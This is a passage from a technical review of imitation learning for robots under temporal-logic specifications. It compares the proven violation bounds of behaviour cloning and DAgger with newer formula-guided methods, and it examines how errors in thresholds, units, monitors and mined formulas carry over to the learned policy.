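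Wang and colleagues also assume that the formula doesn't conflict with the instruction. If the instruction is to visit a shelf at *x* = 8 m and the formula is "always *x* ≤ 5 m", no flight can satisfy both. The model will still produce actions, and the method doesn't detect the conflict. The conflict would be harder to notice if the formula set a deadline slightly too short for the distance.

Even without a conflict, there is no proof that a flight will satisfy its formula. The formula influences the model's actions but doesn't restrict them, and verifying the model is infeasible, as it is for other large robot policies. Of the flights, 18% violated formulas from the training data, and the worst of these had a robustness of −1.62, compared with −9.11 without a formula.

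All the flights took place in a simulator that moved the drone to the positions the model predicted, so the results are little evidence of how well a real drone would follow those positions in wind. The model also chose new actions only every 40 steps, or four seconds, which is a long time if something unexpected enters the drone's path.

### Formulas as the task language and at run time

Other work from 2026 uses formulas differently. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents TL-VLA, in which a formula replaces the instruction altogether. TL-VLA learns from ordinary demonstrations of each task, without sorting them by robustness. On CALVIN, a simulated manipulation benchmark, it completed all five tasks in a row in 62.3% of attempts, compared with 54.2% for a version of Logic-VLA that Liu, Sun and colleagues had adapted. CALVIN gives the robot one task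 at a time, so it hardly tests temporal rules. *Vision-TL-Action* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates whole trajectories from images and a formula. Its manipulation data contains only trajectories that satisfy the formulas, and it makes no use of violating ones. *GraF-VTA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests a successor that replans as it goes. On a simulated car, the successor solved 64% of its tasks at least once in 1,024 attempts, compared with 27% for an adapted Logic-VLA.

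A formula can also restrict a trained model's actions while the robot is moving. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) uses models that give a probability for each of a few possible actions. For each action, a program simulates what would happen if a second policy, built to satisfy the formula, took over afterwards. The robot then chooses only among actions after which the formula can still be satisfied, in proportion to their original probabilities. This guarantees that the formula is satisfied if the simulation matches the robot exactly and the second policy can satisfy the formula from the start. All 200 simulated runs for each of six combinations of model and second policy satisfied the formula. Task success fell most for the model trained by imitation, from 81.5% to 71.5% or 59%, depending on the second policy. The formula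 probably forced this model into states that its demonstrations didn't cover, which is another case of covariate shift.

*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) uses an LTL automaton to choose among action chunks that a policy proposes. A second network predicts the outcome of each chunk, such as an open drawer, and the robot carries out the chunk with the most predicted progress through the automaton. Neither network is trained on formulas, so the demonstrations need only contain the individual behaviours. On six combined tasks in CALVIN, the method satisfied the whole formula in 94.3% of runs on average, and it also worked on a real arm that poured crackers into two bowls in turn. The method looks only one outcome ahead, so Zoellner and colleagues don't claim a guarantee.

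## What is guaranteed, compared with behaviour cloning and DAgger

Most of the methods discussed so far, including Logic-VLA, offer no proof that the robot will satisfy its formula. Behaviour cloning and DAgger have proven bounds on accumulated cost, and with a small change these also limit how often a policy breaks a rule. They give a baseline for judging what the specification-based methods add.

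### Bounds on accumulated cost

The classical bounds assign each time step a cost between 0 and 1 and compare the policy's expected total cost over T steps with the expert's. For behaviour cloning, let ε be the probability, averaged over the steps, that the policy picks a different action from the expert in a state the expert visits. The policy's expected total cost is then at most the expert's plus T²ε. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives this bound. One factor of T arises because the policy has T opportunities to make a mistake, and the other because a single mistake can raise the cost of every later step.

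Ross and colleagues cite an example in which errors can grow this way. A program predicts a sequence, using each output as the next input. One wrong output makes the following ones wrong too, until a second error cancels the first. Over 200 steps with an error rate of 0.001, the program would produce 0.2 wrong outputs on average if every input were correct. When it uses its own outputs, the formula for this example gives an average of about 18, and the bound allows 40.

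DAgger's bound uses two other quantities: ε′, the policy's error on its own runs, and u, the most that one wrong action can raise the expected total cost if the expert takes control immediately afterwards. The policy's expected cost is at most the expert's plus uTε′. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the run is. But if some mistakes ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than behaviour cloning's.

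This second bound applies to any policy whose error on its own runs is known, however it was trained. DAgger is a way to make that error small. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, one of DAgger's policies has an error on its own runs close to the lowest that any single policy could achieve on all the states collected. Their proof assumes a strongly convex loss, a condition that neural networks don't meet. If no available policy fits the collected states well, ε′ stays large.

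### From cost to broken rules

These bounds apply to a formula if every step has a cost of 0 and a run that violates the formula gets a cost of 1 at the end. The expected total cost is then the probability of a violation. This works for any formula that is decided within T steps, but not for "visit both offices again and again forever".

For behaviour cloning, let a deterministic expert and the policy start in the same situation, with the same behaviour from everyone else. Their runs are identical until the policy picks a different action. If it never does, it satisfies the formula exactly when the expert does. The probability of at least one different action in T steps is at most Tε, so

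policy's violation rate ≤ expert's violation rate + Tε.

One factor of T disappears because a run either violates the formula or doesn't, so a mistake can't add a new penalty at every later step.

For DAgger, let the policy drive the first *t* steps and the expert the rest. With *t* = 0 the expert drives the whole run, and with *t* = T the policy does. Each increase of *t* by one hands one more action to the policy. This makes a difference only if the policy's action is wrong, and then raises the probability of a violation by at most u, which now means the largest such increase that one wrong action followed by expert control can cause. Adding up the T steps gives

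policy's violation rate ≤ expert's violation rate + uTε′.

With T = 200, ε = ε′ = 0.001 and u = 0.1, the added term is 0.2 for behaviour cloning and 0.02 for DAgger. If the expert violates the rule in 1% of its runs, the policy violates it in at most 21% of runs with behaviour cloning and 3% with DAgger. Setting the two errors equal favours DAgger, because its policy has to be right in a wider range of states. But with u = 0.1, DAgger's bound is still lower as long as ε′ is less than ten times ε.

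The size of u depends on the rule. For "never collide", u is close to 1 if a single action can make a crash unavoidable, because no expert can undo a collision. For "eventually reach the shelf", a wrong turn matters little while there is plenty of time, but just before a deadline it can make the robot miss it.

Because u is a maximum, one dangerous state determines it for the whole run. The proof by Ross and colleagues gives a more precise result, in which the gap between the policy and the expert equals the average increase caused by the policy's action at each step, summed over all steps. Suppose a policy makes an average of 0.2 mistakes per run. In 95% of cases a mistake raises the probability of a collision by 0.01, and in the other 5%, when another car is close, by 0.9. With u = 0.9, the bound on the gap is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, but the exact gap is 0.2 × (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.9), or about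 0.011. More than four fifths of this comes from the 5% of mistakes made near another car. Removing those mistakes therefore reduces violations of the rule far more than removing the same number elsewhere, which is the best theoretical reason for using a formula to choose training data.

### The monitor's memory

The argument for DAgger assumes that the current state contains everything that affects the rest of the run, including whether it will violate the formula. A car's position and speed are not enough for a rule such as (not *entered* until *clear*). Two cars can be at the same point in the junction at the same speed, even though one waited for the junction to clear and the other didn't. Only the car that waited can still satisfy the formula, so u has no definite value for that position and speed.

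The state therefore has to include the monitor's memory. For an LTL formula, this can be the current stage of an automaton like the one in Fan and Zhu's method. An STL formula may also need timers. For example, to check the rule that the car must nearly stop within a second of another car getting close, the monitor has to track how long ago the distance fell below 5 m.

The policy also needs this memory if the expert's actions depend on it. Suppose a robot has to visit shelf A before shelf B and passes the same corner on the way to each. The expert turns left there the first time and right the second. A policy with no record of whether the robot has visited shelf A will be wrong at that corner at least half the time, and more demonstrations won't help. If the expert's action depends only on what the policy observes, as with braking for a visible car, only the calculation of u needs the memory.

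### Counting runs that contain a mistake

The term Tε counts every mistake, but only whether a run contains a mistake matters for the bound. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert in 1% of expert runs, 20 times in each of those runs. Over 200 steps, ε is again 0.001 and Tε is 0.2. The policy drives exactly as the expert does in 99% of situations, so its violation rate can exceed the expert's by at most 0.01. The share of held-out expert runs with any disagreement is therefore a better measure than the error per step.

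Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use this idea to improve the bound for behaviour cloning. They consider payoffs whose total over a run can vary by at most R, and for a formula R is 1. Training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. After n expert runs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's violation rate exceeds the expert's by at most

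8 · ln(2|Π| / δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. The length of the run doesn't appear. For a million candidate policies, 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.14. It grows quickly with the size of the policy, however. A tiny network with 100 weights of 8 bits each has 2^800 possible settings and would need about 32,000 runs for the same bound.

The result assumes that the expert is deterministic, that one of the candidate policies matches it exactly, and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If no candidate matches the expert, the factor T can reappear. If the expert sometimes acts differently in the same state, as people do, the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

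This also changes the comparison with DAgger. The figures of 0.2 and 0.02 above are for equal error rates, not equal amounts of data. In the analysis by Foster and colleagues, DAgger's bound is proportional to uT · ln|Π| / n. With u = 0.1 and T = 200, uT is 20, so DAgger has a weaker bound than behaviour cloning for the same number of runs. Foster and colleagues also prove that, when costs accumulate at every step, no method that queries the expert during learning can improve on behaviour cloning for every class of policies.

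Queries still help in some cases. In one example, the expert's action in a state it never visits would show which of two candidate policies it follows. A method that deliberately goes to that state needs only a few runs, whereas behaviour cloning and DAgger both need many. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but SGDA's search for unusual situations also relies on the idea that the most informative situations may be ones that ordinary runs rarely reach.

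### Steering angles and other continuous actions

So far, an action has counted as wrong whenever it differs from the expert's. That makes sense when a robot chooses among a few options, but a network will almost never output exactly the expert's steering angle. ε is then 1, and a Tε of 200 is meaningless as an upper bound on a probability. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that more data doesn't solve this. Even for a simple one-dimensional function without noise, n samples can reduce the average error to about 1/n while the probability of an exact match stays at zero.

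Ignoring small errors doesn't solve the problem either, because they can grow. Simchowitz and colleagues construct control problems in which the error during execution is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the error on expert data, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. Over 200 steps, that factor is about 17,000. This happens even though the systems settle without control and the experts are smooth and deterministic, which one would expect to make imitation easy.

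The difficulty arises because the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. The construction uses two systems with an expert for each, and the demonstrations don't show clearly enough which system the learner is controlling. Each expert's policy stabilizes its own system and destabilizes the other. Sending zero commands would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a system, zero commands led to larger errors at first but eventually did better than all the learned policies.

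The result applies to smooth policies that depend only on the current state and are deterministic or add the same kind of noise everywhere. More complex policies can get around it, as can expert data spread widely enough around the usual path. If the system is unstable without control, however, no algorithm can avoid exponential error growth by learning from ordinary expert runs alone, so only different data helps.

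*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common practices limit compounding errors. If the system is stable by itself, predicting sufficiently long action chunks is enough, because the policy doesn't react to its own errors within a chunk and so can't amplify them. Otherwise, adding random noise while the expert performs some of the demonstrations is enough. Neither practice requires going back to the expert after training. In a test on a simulated humanoid, adding plain noise also worked more reliably than DAgger, which was hurt by poor runs from its half-trained policies.

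The theorem limits how far a policy strays from the expert's path on average, but collisions depend on a few states close to an obstacle, which undirected noise rarely reaches. This is why random noise could be hardly better than behaviour cloning at avoiding obstacles in the SAFE-GIL experiments without contradicting the theorem. Exponential growth also isn't inevitable in practice. Foster and colleagues trained policies for a simulated two-legged walker with continuous actions and found that longer runs did not noticeably increase the gap to the expert.

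Neither continuous-action paper considers formulas, but robustness can connect their bounds to a formula. Zhang and colleagues add up the squared differences between the policy's states and actions and the expert's, counting at most 1 per step, and bound the expected total. Suppose the bound is 0.0009 and the rule is to stay 2 m from a fixed obstacle. A deviation of 0.3 m or more at any step contributes at least 0.09, so it can occur in at most 0.0009 / 0.09 = 1% of runs. If the expert also has a robustness of at least 0.3 m in 99% of its runs, the policy violates the rule in at most 2%. If the expert only just satisfies the rule, even a tiny deviation can cause a violation, which is a reason to prefer demonstrations with a comfortable margin.

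### The expert's violations and lucky runs

All the bounds on violation rates add an error term to the expert's own rate. For behaviour cloning, the same argument shows that the policy's rate also can't be more than Tε below the expert's. If the expert violates a rule in 35% of its runs and Tε is 0.2, the policy's rate lies between 15% and 55%. DAgger's labels come from the same expert, so more rounds don't remove the expert's violations either.

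Dropping the violating runs from the training set seems an obvious remedy, but it only partly works. Suppose an expert takes a risky action in half of its runs, such as pulling out in front of an approaching car, and the risky action violates the rule half the time. Out of 100 runs:

- 50 are safe and satisfy the rule.
- 25 are risky and satisfy it.
- 25 are risky and violate it.

The filter keeps the first 75 runs. A third of these are risky, so a perfect imitator takes the risk a third of the time and violates the rule in about 17% of its runs. This is below the expert's 25% but above zero, because the filter keeps runs in which the expert took the risk and got lucky.

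If the new policy then drives and a filter removes its runs that violate the rule too, the next policy violates the rule in 10% of its runs, and the one after that in about 6%. The rate approaches zero, but only after many violations. If the expert *always* takes the risk in this situation, every run that remains after filtering contains the risky action, and the policy continues to violate the rule half the time.

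Luck here means anything that affects the outcome but the policy can't observe. If the risky action causes a crash only when the other car is fast, and the policy can see its speed, then the remaining runs show the action only with slow cars. A good imitator will learn to take the action only in those cases and so avoid the crashes. A higher robustness threshold can also help, because lucky runs often have small margins. If the higher threshold removes 15 of the 25 lucky runs and none of the safe ones, the violation rate falls to about 8%.

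### The cost of oversampling rare situations

Training on many rare situations makes the training data unlike the situations the robot will meet. This could make the policy worse in ordinary situations, but there is a limit to how much. Let *p* be how often a situation occurs in deployment, and *q* how often it occurs in the training data. The average deployment error is the sum of *p* × error over all situations, which equals the sum of (*p*/*q*) × *q* × error. Therefore

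deployment error ≤ largest *p*/*q* × training error.

Here, "training error" means error on new expert runs drawn in the same proportions as the training data, because a network can fit the runs it has seen much better than new ones.

Suppose another car cuts in during 2% of crossings, and the training data raises this to 50%. The ratio of deployment frequency to training frequency is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 for cut-ins and 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 for ordinary crossings, so the average deployment error is at most 1.96 times the training error. The error on cut-ins alone is at most twice the training error, compared with up to 50 times the training error under natural proportions. For the same training error, oversampling therefore at most roughly doubles the bound for average driving and makes the bound for cut-ins 25 times tighter.

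Shah and colleagues do not prove a bound of this kind for SGDA, but their procedure satisfies one. Half of the final 400 expert runs came from uniformly drawn situations, so every situation has at least half its uniform frequency in the training data, whatever the search added. The ratio is therefore at most 2 for a robot deployed in uniformly drawn situations. It could be much larger in real traffic, where situations occur in different proportions. Mixing in ordinary data is an easy way for any method that searches for failures to keep ordinary situations from becoming too rare in the training data.

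The bound no longer holds when a situation is missing from the training data, because *q* is then zero. A strict filter can cause this by removing every recording of a cut-in. Even with a small ratio, the bound may be too loose to be useful. SGDA's crossings lasted about 450 steps, so with a training error of 0.001 and a ratio of 2, the bound would still allow a violation rate 2 × 450 × 0.001 = 0.9 above the expert's.

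### What test runs can establish

Testing the finished policy directly often gives a better bound than any of this theory. If the policy violates the rule with probability *p*, the probability of 300 independent runs without a violation is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5% for *p* = 1%. So 300 runs without a violation give 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most about 1%. More generally, the upper limit after *n* runs without a violation is about 3/*n*. With one violation in 300 runs, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

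This calculation doesn't require ε or u, works for continuous actions and any network, and already includes violations copied from the expert. But the test situations must be drawn independently from those the robot will meet, which again rules out runs chosen by a search. For example, 100 violations in 300 such runs would not show that the robot fails a third of the time.

The policy must also be fixed before the test. Suppose someone trains 20 policies that each violate the rule in 1% of runs, tests each of them 300 times, and keeps one that has no violations. The chance that at least one policy passes this way is about 63%, although none of them is better than the others. The same problem affects a loop that retrains until a test has no violations, so the final policy needs a fresh set of test runs.

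We can estimate an upper bound on how often the policies that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues called "likely correct" fail. If we ignore the optimised searches, a million random simulations without a violation limit the failure rate to about 3 in a million starts. Allowing for the ten rounds of the car experiment raises this to about 5 in a million. This bound is strong, but it applies only to the simulated car and to starts drawn in the same way.

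Showing that a policy's violation rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a violation, which is too many for most physical tests. A verifier's proof needs no test runs, and it doesn't depend on the expert's violation rate or the length of the run. But as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, no algorithm can decide for every nonlinear system whether a policy meets its specification. A verifier that never accepts a bad policy will therefore sometimes fail to accept a good one.

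### The methods side by side

In the table, "nothing" means there is no proven limit on how often the learned policy violates its specification. The third column gives the conditions for the proof.

| Method | What is proven | Assumptions | What is only measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The violation rate is at most the expert's plus Tε | Deterministic expert; actions that the policy can match exactly | ε, on new expert runs |
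| DAgger | The violation rate is at most the expert's plus uTε′ | The same, plus a known u and a state that includes the monitor's memory | ε′, on the policy's own runs |
| SGDA (Shah and colleagues) | Nothing | None | How often the learner's outcome matches the expert's |
| Counterexample search (Dang and colleagues) | Nothing, even when the search finds no violation | None | Which requirements the network fails, compared with the expert |
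| Formula in the loss (Innes and Ramamoorthy) | A path with zero constraint loss satisfies the formula, for that input only | The smoothed loss is close enough to the exact one | Average constraint loss on new inputs |
| Verifier in the loop (Ravanbakhsh and colleagues) | Every run from the starting set reaches the goal | A verifier that accepts only what it can prove; exact equations and state | In the 2019 case studies, no violation in a million simulations and a search |
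| Ranking demonstrations (Puranic and colleagues) | Each update raises the average score of the stored runs | Accurate formulas; one demonstration that satisfies all of them; continued exploration | Success rates and the number of demonstrations needed |
| Automaton stages (Fan and Zhu) | A later stage always gives a higher reward per step | None, since the reward formula ensures it | Discounted visits to the accepting stage |
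| Temporal Logic Imitation | The robot satisfies the formula despite a finite number of disturbances | Convex modes; reliable sensors; only known mode changes; a finite number of cuts | Success in 30 disturbed trials |
| SAFE-GIL | Nothing about the learned policy | None | Collision and success rates |
| Logic-VLA | Nothing | None | How often flights satisfy the formula and complete the task |

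## How errors in the specification carry over to the robot

All of these bounds and measurements apply to the formula as written. If the formula requires a distance of 2 m where only 4 m is safe, a verifier can prove that a dangerous policy satisfies it. A formula that only selects data affects the policy indirectly, so its errors are harder to notice. They make some situations too common in the training data and others too rare, and they give some recordings the wrong verdict.

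### A braking threshold that the expert rarely crosses

In SGDA, which compares the expert's outcomes with the learner's, the rule against abrupt braking has a threshold of 40% of the maximum braking force. In 2023, Shah and colleagues repeated their experiment with the human-trained expert, using thresholds between 20% and 50% and leaving the other two properties unchanged. They tested the learner on 500 uniformly drawn crossings and measured how often it broke the braking rule in situations where the expert broke it.

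Between 0.2 and 0.4, the match rate hardly changed, although the share of expert runs that broke the rule fell from just under 30% to just over 20%. At 0.5, fewer than 10% of the runs broke it, and the match rate collapsed for both SGDA and uniform sampling, though SGDA still did better.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the method needs violations to be reasonably frequent. If fewer than 10% of runs contain one, the 200 initial expert runs include fewer than about 20 examples. They expect a larger pool of situations and more rounds of aggregation to help, and they suggest measuring how often each property fails before choosing these settings. They also mention a second cause, which is that the expert brakes very hard for only a few time steps, and the learners had trouble copying this.

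Uniform sampling ignores the threshold when it collects data, so a badly aimed search can't explain why its match rate fell. The test itself gets harder at 0.5, because it counts only the rarest and hardest braking. Suppose the expert's braking peaks at 0.55 and the learner's at 0.47. The two would match at a threshold of 0.4 but not at 0.5, even though neither car's driving has changed.

The experiment also used the same threshold for the search and the test, so it shows how well SGDA works with a given threshold, but not what happens when a user enters 0.5 and cares about 0.4. In that case, SGDA would classify a run with a peak of 0.45 as gentle braking and wouldn't look for more like it.

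A filter can do harm if its threshold is too low or too high. Suppose the smallest distance to the other car is spread evenly between 1 and 5 m over 100 recordings. A threshold of 2 m removes 25 of them, and a threshold of 3 m removes 50. If 3 m is the right value and the user enters 2 m, the cars get too close in a third of the 75 recordings that remain. If 2 m is right and the user enters 3 m, the filter discards 25 good recordings. The learner may need these most, because they show the expert coming close to the other car and handling it correctly.

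An easy check is to run the monitor again with slightly different thresholds. Here, moving the threshold from 2 to 2.2 m changes five verdicts out of 100. If such a small change alters 30 verdicts, somebody should watch those recordings before trusting the filter.

### Differences that no property records

Shah and colleagues treat all collisions as the same, which affects both the score and the choice of new data. If the only collisions occur in 20 situations where the expert scrapes the other car at 5 km/h and the learner hits it at 40 km/h, the outcomes match every time, so collisions get a selection weight of zero. The selection then stops favouring collisions while the learner is still badly wrong about them, and further rounds don't correct this as long as the expert and the learner both keep crashing.

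A fourth property, such as "no impact above 10 km/h", would separate the two kinds of collision. The expert's 20 runs would fall in one class and the learner's 20 in another, and both classes would get the maximum weight of 1. But the number of classes would double from 8 to 16. Four of the 16 combine a hard impact with no collision, which is impossible, and the search would waste some attempts on them.

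The user first has to notice that a property is missing, for example by looking for pairs of runs that share a class but have very different trajectories. The trajectory distances that Shah and colleagues used to evaluate the finished policies could help find these pairs. Watching the ten most dissimilar pairs in the collision class would probably reveal the difference in speed.

If a specification omits a rule, a filter applied to existing recordings keeps every one that breaks only that rule. A ranking can put such recordings at the top if breaking the missing rule makes the written ones easier to satisfy. For example, a driver who mounts the kerb to get around another car may arrive earlier and keep a larger distance than one who waits.

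### Changing the units changes the ranking

Robustness compares margins as plain numbers, whatever their units. Take the rule "keep a minimum distance and stay below a speed limit", and two demonstrations that both satisfy it:

| Demonstration | Distance margin | Speed margin | Robustness (the smaller number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, speed in m/s | 0.5 m | 3 m/s | 0.5 |
| B, speed in m/s | 1.0 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 |
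| A, speed in km/h | 0.5 m | 10.8 km/h | 0.5 |
| B, speed in km/h | 1.0 m | 1.44 km/h | 1.0 |

Demonstration A ranks higher when speed is in m/s, but B ranks higher when it is in km/h because B's speed margin no longer determines its score. A filter with a robustness threshold of zero keeps both demonstrations in either unit, so the choice of units affects only methods that rank or weight demonstrations or use a nonzero threshold.

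Adding the margins instead of taking the smaller one doesn't solve the problem. With distance in metres, the sums are 3.5 for A and 1.4 for B, but in centimetres they are 53 and 100.4, so the ranking reverses.

The usual remedy is to divide each margin by a typical value so that the units cancel, but the result then depends on what counts as typical. One option is the largest margin in the data set. With only A and B, the largest margins are 1.0 m and 3 m/s. A's margins become 0.5 and 1, B's become 1 and 0.13, and A ranks first. Adding a third demonstration with a distance margin of 10 m and a speed margin of 1 m/s changes A's margins to 0.05 and 1 and B's to 0.1 and 0.13. B then overtakes A, although neither recording has changed.

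*Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) trains robots with STL formulas and scales the formulas' robustness in a way that is less sensitive to outliers. It divides each formula's robustness by a quantile of its size in successful runs, then applies tanh, which squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. A robustness equal to the quantile gives 0.76, and one three times as large gives 0.995, so a formula whose robustness is naturally large can't dominate the others. But the program scales each formula's robustness only after computing it, so a single formula that joins an angle and a distance can still mix their units.

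For safety rules, it seems better to choose the scales by hand, because others can then question the judgement that, for example, 0.5 m of distance is worth as much as 1 m/s of speed. Choosing between m/s and km/h involves the same kind of judgement, but it goes unnoticed. If nobody wants to make that judgement, a method can instead rank one demonstration above another only when the first is at least as good on every requirement, which would leave A and B unranked.

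### False alarms from the monitor

A correct formula still gives wrong verdicts if the monitor gets wrong readings. A simulator provides exact positions, but on a real road the monitor has to estimate them from cameras or radar.

Suppose 5% of runs violate the rule, and the monitor flags 90% of these and 10% of the runs that satisfy the rule. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 violate the rule, and the monitor flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950, so only 45 of the 140 flagged runs, or about 32%, are real violations.

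How much this matters depends on the use of the verdicts:

- A filter that drops flagged runs keeps 860, of which only 5 are violations. Their share falls from 5% to 0.6%, at the cost of 95 good runs.
- If the expert gives corrections wherever the monitor raises an alarm, about two thirds of the flagged runs need none. The extra labels are correct, but they cost the expert's time.
- If the training pushes the policy away from flagged runs, as Logic-VLA does with its violating flights, two thirds of the supposedly bad examples are good ones.

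The last case is the most harmful because the error changes what the policy learns to avoid. Logic-VLA reduces the risk by using only flights that clearly violate the formula. A second check of the flagged runs also helps. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its errors are independent of the first's, it confirms about 41 of the 45 real violations and about 10 of the 95 runs flagged by mistake, so about 81% of the confirmed runs are real violations.

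Independence is a strong assumption, since two cameras facing a low sun can fail together. Clustered errors are also worse for a filter. If all 95 false alarms come from the 100 runs recorded in low sun, only about five of those runs remain, and the policy hardly learns to drive in that light. The monitor's overall figures would be the same if the false alarms were spread across all the runs.

A search for violations makes false alarms more common, because it steers towards whatever the monitor flags as a violation. If the monitor misclassifies a shadow as a car, an optimiser may return many situations with shadows. It's therefore worth watching a few counterexamples before asking an expert to demonstrate the right response.

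### People misread temporal logic

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested one argument for using formulas, which is that people can read and check them. Its 62 participants, some of whom already knew formal methods, judged whether sets of STL rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simple game of capture the flag. On average, they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to judge specifications valid, so they were more accurate on valid ones than on invalid ones. Participants who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

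Writing formulas is difficult too. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied learners and researchers over two years, with three written surveys and one round in which people thought aloud. Participants translated between English and LTL in both directions and judged whether particular runs satisfied a formula. Translating English into LTL caused the most errors, and one recurring mistake was leaving out an "always".

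Omitting "always" from an LTL formula can disable a rule completely. Suppose somebody wants the car to go slowly whenever another car is within 5 m, and writes "if *close*, then *slow*". This formula applies only to the first time step. If the cars start far apart in every recording, every recording satisfies the formula. A filter then removes nothing and a search for violations finds nothing, just as if the car had always followed the intended rule.

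Both studies concern people's understanding of formulas, not robots trained using those formulas, so they don't show how often such mistakes spoil a data set. But they are a good reason to test a formula by running the monitor on a few trajectories whose verdicts are obvious, including at least one that breaks each part of the rule. One trajectory in which the car speeds past another at 1 m would expose the missing "always". Because people tend to accept a formula that looks reasonable, it may also help to ask them for a bad run that the formula allows, instead of asking whether the formula is correct.

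### Mining a formula from successful demonstrations

If people write formulas badly, an algorithm could instead infer them from demonstrations, which is known as specification mining. Most early methods needed both runs that satisfied the formula and runs that violated it, but asking a person to demonstrate a crash can be unsafe. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, a June 2020 conference paper by Chou, Ozay and Berenson, presents a method that uses only successful demonstrations.

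Successful demonstrations alone reveal little about the rule, because any formula that they all satisfy could be the rule, including formulas that are true of every run. *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson), a longer version of the work, narrows the choice by assuming that the demonstrator also tries to keep some quantity low, such as the length of the path. Under this assumption, if the demonstrator takes a detour, the rule must have required it.

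Suppose a robot has to visit region 1 and then region 2. One demonstration visits both, and region 1 lies on the way to region 2. If the algorithm assumes that the demonstrator prefers shorter routes, it can rule out "visit region 1 or region 2", because visiting just one would have been shorter. It can't rule out "visit both, in any order", because that rule has the same shortest route. To learn the order, the algorithm needs another demonstration, from a starting point where visiting region 1 first makes the route longer.

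Checking that no better route exists would mean searching all possible routes, so Chou and colleagues use a weaker, local condition. Wherever the demonstrator enters or avoids a region and dropping that constraint could improve the route, the formula must make the constraint necessary. Under mild assumptions, their algorithm finds the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, if one exists.

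The same reasoning locates the boundaries of the regions. If a path bends around an invisible box and would be shorter if it cut the corner, the box's edge must touch the path at the bend. Often, many boxes still fit the demonstrations. For a formula whose structure is known, Chou and colleagues can compute which points lie inside all of these boxes and which lie outside all of them. A plan that relies only on these points satisfies the formula whichever box is correct. A monitor could similarly mark a recording as undecided when it passes through points that are inside some of these boxes but outside others.

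The assumption about cost can also produce rules that nobody intended. If a person always walks the robot around a doormat out of habit, the algorithm may explain the detour by inferring that the mat is forbidden. But if the person never had a reason to take the robot near a hole in the floor, avoiding the hole required no detour, so the demonstrations contain no evidence that it is forbidden.

### Learning from what the expert didn't do

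Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, generate the missing violations automatically. Their method alternates between two programs:

1. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates formulas, looking for one that every expert run satisfies and that as many runs as possible by earlier learned policies violate.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy to earn as much task reward as it can while satisfying this formula. Its runs join the examples for the next round.

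A formula's score is the share of the learned policies' runs that violate it, or zero if any expert run violates it. A trivially true formula therefore scores zero, because no run violates it. A separate penalty discourages large formulas. Suppose the expert always waits at a red light, but the first learned policies drive through it because that earns the reward sooner. The formula "don't enter until the light is green" then scores well, because their runs violate it and the expert's don't.

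Cho and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with known rules. The table shows how often runs that satisfied an example of a learned formula violated the true rule:

| Task | True rule, in words | Violations of the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3% |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% |
| Wiping a surface | Press hard enough between two points, and not before | 0% |
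| Inserting a peg | Keep the peg in contact with the hole and the gripper | 11.2% |

So a robot can follow the learned formula perfectly and still break the true rule in almost a fifth of its runs. The learned formula for the second task has a loophole. It has the form "(...) until *red*", so a run that starts in the red region satisfies it immediately, without having to visit green or blue. The paper doesn't report how many of the violations arose this way.

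The results get worse when the setting changes. The peg demonstrations used holes tilted by at most 10°, and the test used tilts of 45° and 90° in both directions. Policies trained at the test tilts with the learned formulas violated the true rule in 63.3% of runs. Cho and colleagues point out that the violations were mostly slight and that the training allowed some violations in exchange for reward, so the formula only partly explains the result. ILCL still did better than the five methods it was compared with.

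The method also requires every demonstration to follow the true rule. If one of 100 expert runs breaks it, the true rule scores zero, and the algorithm has to choose another rule that permits the mistake.

### Formulas from a video and thresholds from a robot

Atasever and colleagues released Video2STL in September 2026. It divides the work between a video and a set of successful robot runs:

1. A vision-language model watches a video of someone doing the task and lists the events in order, using a fixed vocabulary such as "near", "grasped" and "at goal". If the vocabulary lacks an important concept, the model has to report this instead of inventing a word, which makes some omissions visible.
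2. The model turns the list into several STL formulas without numbers, such as "eventually the cube moves towards the goal, and soon afterwards it is at the goal".
3. A program sets the thresholds and time limits from 70% of the robot runs. For an upper limit, it may take the value that 95% of the measurements stay below.
4. A consistency filter tests each formula on the other 30% of the runs. It keeps the formula if the 10th percentile of its robustness is at least zero, which means that roughly nine in ten runs satisfy it.

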